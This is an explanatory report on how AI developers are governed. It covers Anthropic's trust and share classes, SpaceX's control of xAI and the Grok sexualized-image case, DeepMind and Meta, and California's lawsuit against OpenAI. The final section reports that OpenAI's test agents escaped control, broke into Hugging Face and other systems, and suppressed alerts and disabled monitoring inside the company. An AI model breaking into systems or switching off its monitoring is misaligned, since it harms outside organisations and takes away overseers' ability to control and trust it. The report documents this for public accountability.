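After Class F expires, the ordinary shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, an arrangement KSL compares to US Senate elections. Companies once used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs more than one annual election to replace most of the directors.

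Because the trust's share has no expiry date, Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The trust would still have no authority over daily decisions, but no group of founders would be guaranteed a majority of the general vote. If the founders remain for decades, this may matter little during the most dangerous period of AI development, which Anthropic's leaders expect much sooner.

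### What investors received

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Trading began on 19 November under the symbol ANT. When the offering closed the next day, investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares (Anthropic, 2026), roughly 6% of the company.

Anthropic warned these shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote, and that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. Critics object that public investors have little say over strategy. For safety, this is partly the purpose, since investors who cannot replace the board also cannot punish it for delaying a model.

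The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue over the directors' balancing duty. At the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's May funding round, they would have had to hold about $19 billion of stock to bring a suit. Since the listing, they need only $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% after the offering, before the underwriters bought additional shares that slightly diluted both stakes. Their Class N shares have the same claim on profits as Class A shares. If Amazon or Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes. Such a sale would reduce the voting weight of other Class A shareholders but not the founders' 50.1%.

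Early investors used to have more formal influence. In 2023 Anthropic gave its newer investors the right to elect a director. According to loops, earlier charters required approval from either that director or 61% of the board for certain matters listed in a confidential agreement. By September 2026 the charter gave the director special power only over some share issuances, and the listing removed the separate seat.

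Suppliers have other kinds of leverage. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing, which delivery milestones release payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He cautions that these rights alone do not prove that any supplier has pressured Anthropic.

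Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and related infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, so it can probably survive a pause of some months without asking a supplier for money. A long pause would be harder because Anthropic would still owe payments for the computers while earning less from its models. Directors would have to consider this even if no investor could vote against them.

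### Who can override the trust

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large majorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the figures. AI Lab Watch, a site that monitored AI companies' safety practices, later obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and considered the voting thresholds the only new information in it that was moderately important.

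An automated check of that charter by Longterm Wiki describes two ways to amend the provisions on the trust. Shareholders in general at first needed 75% of the votes, and 85% from a year after the trust's powers had fully phased in. In that later period, the founders' route required the approval of holders of 75% of the founders' own voting common stock. Longterm Wiki treats this approval as one component of the route, so the founders may also have needed another group's consent.

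One 75% figure is therefore a share of all the votes, and the other is a share of the founders' stock alone. The rise to 85% made the trust easier to defend against changes by shareholders in general, because opponents had needed more than 25% of the votes to block a change and now needed only a little more than 15%. This protection was weaker if the founders could use their own route with far fewer votes.

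Other provisions seemed to protect the trust much more strongly. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reads the earlier charter to mean that Class T exists until the trust agrees to convert it, and that Anthropic cannot disempower its holder before then. It calls this reading surprising. In the September 2026 charter, loops likewise found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting Class T required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes.

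Anthropic probably divided the rules between its charter and the trust's founding agreement. A charter can guarantee that Class T elects four directors, while the agreement determines who the trustees are and how they can be replaced. Changing the agreement could then defeat the trust without changing its rights in the charter. As of early October, Anthropic had published neither this agreement nor a related voting agreement, which might also limit whom the trust can appoint.

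The listing gave employees a part in overruling the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule it together. Employees other than the founders vote through Class E, which Popular AI says covers specified protections. On this account, the founders cannot overrule the trust with their 50.1% of the general vote alone, and ordinary shareholders cannot remove the trust against the founders' wishes. Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

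Under the old rule for shareholders in general, a simple 85% threshold, someone who bought enough voting stock could in theory have abolished the trust, appointed managers who cared only about profit and sold the shares at a gain. Class F now rules that out. Even if the old threshold still applied to the general vote, nobody could reach 85% without the founders, because the other shareholders together have at most 49.9%.

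Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that Class T ceases to exist or passes to someone who doesn't share the company's mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Directors would therefore keep their balancing duty, but the trustees would no longer be there to choose directors on the basis of that duty.

### Is the trust too weak?

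Critics of the trust have long argued that a check hardly works if the people it constrains can remove it. Anthropic's founders, who include its chief executive and president, manage the company. Its employees work for them and may own shares that would lose value if the trust delayed an important product. If the trustees replaced four directors over a release, the founders could ask employees to help overturn the trust's power, and the trustees would know this before they acted.

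The risk is easy to imagine after 2023, when OpenAI employees got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, employees could join the founders in a formal vote to change the trust. But the founders would have to persuade staff to support a specific change, and employees who agreed with the trustees could refuse. OpenAI's staff had no such formal way to protect their board.

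There is also a good case for some check on the trustees. They choose their own successors, can serve indefinitely and lose no money if they are wrong. If they elect directors by majority vote, as they elect new trustees, three trustees could replace the majority of the board at a company worth $1.5 trillion. They might misjudge a technical question, come under a government's influence, or block a model whose release would have made the public safer. No attorney general is known to have an agreement with Anthropic like those that California and Delaware reached with OpenAI. Without an override, correcting a mistake by the trustees might require a long lawsuit, if anyone had standing to bring one.

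Anthropic presented the trust as an experiment and wrote that such designs are rarely right on the first try. That was a convincing reason for an override in 2023, but it is a less convincing reason to keep the terms of the trust agreement from the public, since outsiders cannot judge an experiment without knowing its rules.

Who holds the override matters more than whether one exists. Outside shareholders would often want to use it for profit. Founders and employees know more about the technology, and some joined Anthropic because they were worried about the dangers of AI, but they are the people whose decisions the trust may need to reverse. A court, or an independent panel that had to find serious misconduct by the trustees before overriding them, would be slower and know less about AI, but it would not be a party to the dispute.

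The present arrangement is probably most useful when the founders want to be cautious and investors do not, because the founders and the trust together control every board seat and no shareholder can remove them. If the founders want to take a risk that the trustees consider unacceptable, the outcome depends on the directors the trust has chosen and on whether employees side with management.

### Signs of influence

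The trust's appointments are the clearest evidence that it affects Anthropic. Shah credits the first trustees with appointing Kreps and Hastings, who he said had strengthened the company's governance. The trust later appointed Narasimhan, and loops infers that it also chose Liddell. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so if loops is right, the trust selected both directors responsible for the subject it cares about most. However, neither is known as an AI researcher, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic's managers opposed any of these appointments.

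Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trust. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, although Delaware law requires one only every two years. A regular commentary would let trustees disagree publicly with management without dismissing anyone, but it would appear in a document that Anthropic produces.

The founders' share was a more demanding test. Under Delaware law, a board must approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it. When Anthropic asked shareholders to approve the amendment in September, the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied board seats. The chief executive could not have broken a tie, because he would receive some of the new voting power and so had a conflict of interest. The three appointees, voting together, could therefore probably have stopped the plan or demanded changes.

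No public account describes how those directors voted or what the trustees advised. They may have welcomed Class F because it protects Anthropic from investors who would oppose the trust's goals. They may also have obtained concessions in private, such as the requirement that the founders have employees' support before they can overrule the trust. But the plan went ahead, and the trustees now share control of the board with founders who have far more votes than when Anthropic created the trust.

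## xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: AI development under founder control

xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have no counterpart to Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. xAI belongs to SpaceX and DeepMind to Google's parent, Alphabet, and at SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta the founders hold most of the shareholder votes. In the winter of 2025–26, xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced huge numbers of sexualized images of real people, some of them children. Nobody inside the company is known to have tried to stop the tool before its release, so the case is a good test of what outside authorities can do when internal checks are missing.

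### xAI's short time as a benefit corporation

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was formed on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), an extract from Nevada's business register. It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year and to publish a report. Delaware requires no outside assessment.

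xAI gave up the status on 9 May 2024, so it was a benefit corporation for fourteen months at most. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit before its mission. xAI made no announcement, and its own lawyers still described it as a benefit corporation in a lawsuit a year later. The change became widely known only in 2025, when CNBC found it in state records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

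Losing benefit corporation status probably made little difference to what anyone could enforce, since the law generally leaves enforcement to shareholders and Musk controlled the company. The annual outside assessment was a more practical safeguard, because an assessor at the end of 2025 might have asked how xAI planned to prevent abuse of its new image tools.

xAI took over the social network X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of its prospectus, describes both as deals between companies under common control, meaning that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller. By then xAI's parent company had billions of dollars of debt and faced growing regulatory scrutiny over Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden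 xAI* (2026). SpaceX now calls its AI subsidiary SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX, a Texas corporation, listed its shares in June 2026. The public's Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. Musk has about 82% of the votes, although the prospectus's figures imply that he owns slightly less than half of the shares.

Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a nine-member board. Musk holds most of the Class B shares and can elect the other directors too, because he has a majority of all votes. At Anthropic, by contrast, the trust fills four of the seven seats.

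Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as a director, chief executive or chairman. Sen, Kerber and McGee wrote for Reuters that, in practice, Musk is the only person who can fire himself.

Like Anthropic, SpaceX is a controlled company, so Nasdaq does not require most of its directors to be independent. SpaceX said it would use some of the exemptions for controlled companies and did not expect its compensation and nominating committee to be fully independent. It also warned investors that some directors may work for Musk's other companies or sit on their boards. Such a director could lose those positions, as well as the SpaceX board seat, for opposing Musk over Grok.

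### Limits on SpaceX's shareholders

Texas law lets a listed company require shareholders to hold a minimum stake before bringing a derivative suit. SpaceX set the highest minimum allowed, 3% of its shares, which was worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Delaware has no such minimum for ordinary derivative suits. A federal district court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company, though SpaceX acknowledged that further challenges are possible.

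Shareholders who reach 3% must then prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A claim like the one against Blue Bell's directors over food safety would probably be harder to win under this test.

SpaceX's bylaws also restrict where shareholders can sue. In May 2026 the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and California's largest public pension fund objected to six features of the company's governance (The Texas Lawbook). One was mandatory arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. They wrote in their letter that, to their knowledge, no major American company had gone public with such a rule (Fortune, 2026).

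The rule is more complicated than the letter suggests. Under the bylaws described in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shareholders must first go to the Texas Business Court. A case goes to arbitration only if another court issues a final refusal to send it there, and to a federal court in Houston if the courts also refuse to enforce arbitration. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) calls this a "layered system". In every case, shareholders give up juries and class actions, in which many people with small losses share one lawsuit. SpaceX warned that suing alone could cost some shareholders more than they might recover.

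Shareholders can't easily put questions to a vote either. To propose a resolution, they must have held 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone other than Musk together holds less than 18% of the votes, so the sponsor of a resolution on AI safety would have to ask Musk for his support. Bruce Herbert, an investment manager, told Reuters that the structure blocks shareholders' votes, lawsuits and proposals all at once.

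### Grok's images and the company's own response

In December 2025 X gave all users a tool for making and editing images with Grok. A user could take a stranger's photo from X, ask Grok to undress the person and share the result there. One group of researchers estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). At least 23,000 images showed children, according to research cited in Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

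The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images the group examined showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. He and the researchers may have been describing different things, because many of the images showed people in underwear or bikinis.

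Some of the risk came from the company's own product decisions. According to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), SpaceX disclosed before its listing that Grok had "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes with weaker safety filters. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

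By 15 January, X had said publicly that it had measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The British online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), called this "a welcome development". Satter, Wang and Dastin report that xAI blocked requests for sexualized images of real people and stopped users from making them in places where they are illegal. X also limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

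The company acted within about three weeks, but only after a public outcry and a letter from a regulator, and the fix was incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### How regulators and courts responded

Malaysia was among the first countries to act. Its nationwide restriction on Grok took effect on 12 January, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). A national block can take effect long before an investigation ends, but it cuts off every legitimate user. Authorities in Europe and the United States took longer, and most of their cases are still open.

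| Authority | Law | First formal step in 2026 | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (Britain) | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation on 12 January | No finding by mid-October |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation on 26 January | No decision by early December |
| Amsterdam District Court | Dutch law, in a case brought by two charities | Issued an injunction on 26 March | Ordered X and xAI to stop, with daily penalties |
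| French prosecutors | Criminal law | Summoned Musk for questioning in April | Musk did not appear |
| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | Sued on 23 November | Both cases pending |

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search. Ofcom said in February that it could investigate X for spreading the images but could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal ones. So the first major European regulator to act had little power over the developer's decision to release the tool. Britain's data protection regulator opened a case in February that covers how xAI developed Grok.

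In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then X had fixed a flaw in its age checks that let unverified users see pornography. Ofcom noted that this flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that led to the case.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces an investigation into whether X did this before it added Grok's features. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part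 of X or a related system. A duty to assess risks gives little protection if the company can decide which products the assessment covers.

An earlier case suggests how long the Commission's investigation could take. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches unrelated to Grok, including misleading blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is asking a European court to annul the fine, and that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule more than enforcement of its existing ones.

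Three months after the tool's release, a Dutch court issued the first binding order in Europe, prohibiting Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their explicit consent and from producing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online sexual abuse, had sued together with a victim support organisation because it thought regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*).

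The Dutch court set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, reports the European Audiovisual Observatory. A company could reach that limit after 100 days, but the sum is small compared with SpaceX's value of roughly $1.8 trillion at its offer price. The court also barred X from offering Grok on its network while the companies are in breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), and this sanction may have mattered more. X and xAI also had to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied.

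Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the AI subsidiary eleven months after the release. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product", and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". The AI subsidiary replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" misused the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

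Both states claim that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). This argument could have wider effects because it would let a court judge the decision to release a product, not only its advertising.

SpaceX disclosed in August that it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) reports that the sum also covers privacy and patent disputes. The total therefore does not show what Grok's images have cost the company.

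The authorities had unusually good evidence in this case. The images were public, researchers could count them within days, and many were clearly illegal. If a model had a hidden ability to break into computer networks, a regulator might not know there was anything to investigate.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Google promised DeepMind's founders that it would not use their technology for military purposes, and it agreed to set up an ethics board. It never published the board's membership.

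DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal form normally used by nonprofits, because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that April that the talks were over. According to the newspaper's sources, Google thought the proposal made no financial sense after it had spent so much on the laboratory.

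DeepMind's founders had little leverage by then, because they had sold their company and it depended on Google for money and computing power. In 2019 Google waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could have demanded a separate structure as a condition of the sale, when Google still needed their agreement. OpenAI's nonprofit directors were in a stronger position in 2023, because they at least had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive.

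In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. In 2025 Google DeepMind described two internal review bodies. Its Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and products against Google's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg works on extreme risks. Council members can know a lot about a model before its release, but they are employees, and nothing in Alphabet's charter protects the councils from management.

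Google can also rewrite the principles its reviewers apply. In February 2025 it removed a commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. An agreement with an outside body, such as OpenAI's with the two attorneys general, would have made such a change harder.

Google DeepMind's stated mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. If that is right, DeepMind may have lost less in 2021 than its founders believed. But a separate board could at least have objected when Google changed its principles.

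### Votes and shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes through shares with ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, but if they agree, they can replace the board and through it the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They gave up their executive posts in 2019 but remain directors. At SpaceX and Meta, by contrast, the person who controls the vote also runs the company.

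Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, holds about 60% of the company's votes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Meta created an independent Oversight Board in 2020, but it reviews decisions about users' posts and does not approve AI models.

Ordinary shareholders of Alphabet and Meta have tried to influence the companies' AI policies through resolutions. In 2024, investors asked both companies to report on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation, and each proposal got less than a fifth of the votes. Another proposal, which also failed, asked Alphabet's board to make one of its committees formally responsible for overseeing AI.

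These results understate outside support. If Zuckerberg votes against a proposal, the other shareholders have only 40% of the votes. A proposal that receives 16% of the total therefore has 40% of the votes he does not control, and one that receives 25% has a clear majority of them. Such resolutions are usually advisory, so even a majority might not change a company's conduct. They do oblige management to answer the sponsors in public, but SpaceX's 3% threshold will largely prevent this.

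Journalists had more effect at Meta in August 2025. They obtained internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed these passages after a reporter asked about them. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines in an internal review, including the passages that the company could not defend in public.

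### The argument for founder control

Supporters of extra votes for founders argue that this arrangement protects a company from investors who want quick profits. A founder who can't lose a shareholder vote can delay a product, pay for research that may take decades, and ignore a fall in the share price. The founder is also clearly responsible for what happens, whereas directors, managers and a parent body can each blame the others. SpaceX's prospectus also argues that Musk's large stake gives him a strong incentive to make the company succeed.

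The claim about patience has some support. Google paid for DeepMind's research through years of losses, and Meta has spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality with little commercial success. An ordinary board might have stopped either project. But in both cases the founders were waiting for a return on an investment, not giving up revenue to protect outsiders.

Investors sometimes push for caution rather than speed. Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta proposed more reporting and oversight of AI, and pension funds wanted more checks on Musk. In these cases the founders' votes protected management from those investors. Founder control also doesn't reduce pressure from competitors. If Virginia's allegations are true, xAI weakened Grok's safeguards because it was behind its rivals and wanted more users.

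A founder can act quickly. Musk could restrict Grok in January without first persuading a board or a large investor, but he could also release it without persuading anyone. An independent safety committee with power over releases could have asked basic questions about a tool that edits photos of strangers.

When one person is in charge, it is easy to know whom to blame, but accountability also requires someone who can impose a consequence. SpaceX shareholders can't remove Musk and can rarely sue him, and he ignored the French summons. He owns nearly half the shares, so he bears nearly half the cost of any fine, but the harm to the people in the images never appears in the company's accounts.

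Under founder control, safety also depends heavily on who holds that control, and that can change. SpaceX warned that if Musk sold enough of his Class B shares, another holder could gain the power to choose most of the board. A cautious founder's successor could reverse every safety policy, because the company would have no trust, foundation or agreement with a regulator to prevent it.

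## Government action in 2026: investigations, a lawsuit and procurement pressure

Governments can compel an AI developer to hand over documents, sue it or refuse to buy from it. California has used the first two powers against OpenAI since the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But governments do not always push developers to be more cautious. Earlier that year, the US Defense Department penalised Anthropic for refusing to lift two limits on how the military could use its models.

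### From investigation to lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, less than nine months before the break-in. His office announced at the time, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), that it had won concessions ensuring "safety will be prioritized".

Bonta opened a formal investigation by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. He was also watching whether other AI companies obeyed state laws, including those on consumer protection, privacy and data security. At the end of the month he told an interviewer that his team was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according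 to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

Around the same time, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena (a legal order to produce evidence), announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI sent back "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside organisations, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has dealt with Bonta's office constructively.

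The investigation did produce OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control, which the state made public.

Bonta sued on 16 November, about seven weeks after serving the subpoena. If OpenAI was holding back records, that may partly explain why he sued so quickly. In a lawsuit, both sides must normally exchange relevant documents, and lawyers can question employees under oath.

### The claim that OpenAI misled the public

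The state's first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. But according to the complaint, the company deliberately removed safeguards during tests, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

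A court can check much of this by comparing OpenAI's statements with its records. OpenAI has already acknowledged that it did not use its system for monitoring models' reasoning during the tests that led to the break-in. That is awkward for a company accused of promising constant oversight, though much depends on exactly what it promised. The state needs to show only that the statements were likely to deceive people, not that a particular customer relied on them.

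### The claim that OpenAI is a public nuisance

The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that unreasonably harms the community, such as polluting a river. Public officials can ask a court to order abatement, which means making the responsible party end the nuisance.

The state describes several other incidents to show that the danger goes beyond Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises them. OpenAI's agents also got into RubyGems, a repository of software code, and took data from Australian government websites. Other cases involved the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and a German site called DseWiki. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. Some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

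The state also cites later findings from OpenAI. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

This claim is probably harder to win than the first. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed particular organisations rather than the public, and that those organisations can sue for themselves. The state answers that any system connected to the internet could be next. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes although they knew it was poisonous. But that paint was already on the walls,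 while much of the harm California fears from OpenAI has not happened yet.

The nuisance claim targets the harms to outsiders that company law lets directors ignore. Bonta argues in the complaint that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments". If he wins, OpenAI will have to bear more of that cost itself.

### What the state wants from OpenAI

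The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is seeking damages as well, but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief", which does not normally include damages.

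The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted each person who saw a misleading statement, and a million people had seen one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Courts have some freedom in how they count violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on a count of individual communications.

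The order to change OpenAI's practices may matter more than the money. OpenAI's managers could relax its voluntary testing rules themselves, but they would have to go back to the judge to relax the order.

Both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation are defendants. Suing the Foundation makes sense if its directors failed to supervise the company, but any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets, which Bonta is also responsible for protecting.

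### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also said that since July the company had published a technical report and an independent report, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for disclosing similar behaviour.

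The first point is partly true. The evaluator METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or simply instruct the models to behave (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But a common practice can still be unsafe, and OpenAI's agents in particular harmed Hugging Face. The point would be stronger if Bonta ignored similar conduct by OpenAI's competitors.

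OpenAI's reforms since July are a better argument against a sweeping court order than against liability, because a judge might see less need for an order if the company has already fixed the problem. The state can reply that a research model got internet access again in September, two months after the break-in.

### Why California used general consumer law

The caption of Bonta's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. He had more specialised options that the caption does not cite: alleging a breach of the restructuring agreements, or using SB 53, California's law on the safety practices of leading AI developers.

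Despite this choice, the state could still use a violation of SB 53 to support its first claim, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. In February, a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied (Nolan, 2026).

General consumer law reaches more developers than the restructuring agreements, which bind only OpenAI. A ruling that a developer broke the Unfair Competition Law through reckless testing would also be a warning to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Consumer law would probably survive an attempt by Congress to override state AI laws, since such proposals have usually exempted laws that apply to every business.

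The drawback is that the court may never examine OpenAI's governance, because neither claim in the November suit requires Bonta to show what the company's directors considered or whether the Foundation's safety committee could do its job. A claim under the restructuring agreements might require that. The state could win everything it asks for without the public learning whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June.

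Liability for misleading statements could also lead developers to describe their safety practices more vaguely, because a company that promises careful monitoring and fails to provide it is easier to sue than one that promised nothing. A law such as SB 53 could prevent this by forcing developers to publish specific commitments.

### Other states, the FTC and Congress

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct". California did not name him as a defendant. Personal liability may deter a chief executive more than a fine the company can easily pay.

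By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI, Boone reports. They allege that ChatGPT has harmed children, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued over a mass shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. Unlike these cases, which are about a product that people were already using, California's is about research models that OpenAI never offered to customers. It could therefore establish that a developer is legally responsible to the public well before a release.

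A nonprofit law group brought its own suit over the Hugging Face attack in late September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Unlike private plaintiffs, Bonta can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost money or property.

OpenAI also faces questions from authorities that have not sued. Forty-two state attorneys general have been conducting a parallel inquiry, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued demands for information in October 2026. State attorneys general usually rely on consumer protection statutes like California's. The FTC relies mainly on the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. For a first violation, it can usually obtain an order but not a fine, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order.

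Members of Congress have scrutinised Altman's business interests. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, so they could find out how OpenAI's board handles contracts with companies in which Altman owns shares. But Congress cannot fine OpenAI or remove a director.

### The federal government's position

There is still no comprehensive federal law on AI. Barmann notes that a bill backed by OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress in November but had not passed. In autumn 2026 President Trump instead announced a framework for the industry to regulate itself.

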